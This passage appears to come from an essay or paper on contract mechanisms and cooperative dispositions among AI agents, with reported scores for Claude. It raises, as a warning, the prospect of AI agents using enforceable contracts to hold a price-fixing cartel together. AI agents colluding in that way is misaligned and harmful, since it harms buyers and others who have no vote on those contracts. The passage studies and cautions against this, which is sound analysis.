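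The proof also applies to cartels. Sellers all prefer monopoly profits to competitive ones, so a contract that fines any seller for cutting its price could hold a cartel together. Tewolde and colleagues warn about collusion for this reason. Whoever runs a platform for AI agents has to consider people who have no vote on those contracts when deciding which ones to enforce.

Dispositions still matter where no such platform exists or where agents can deal in private. They may also help a mechanism get started, since an agent that begins by cooperating can lead a group away from universal defection. Cooperating first carries some risk for the agent. Claude was sometimes too generous under contracts and averaged only 0.557, though its average rose to 0.798 once selection had made the occasional defectors less common.
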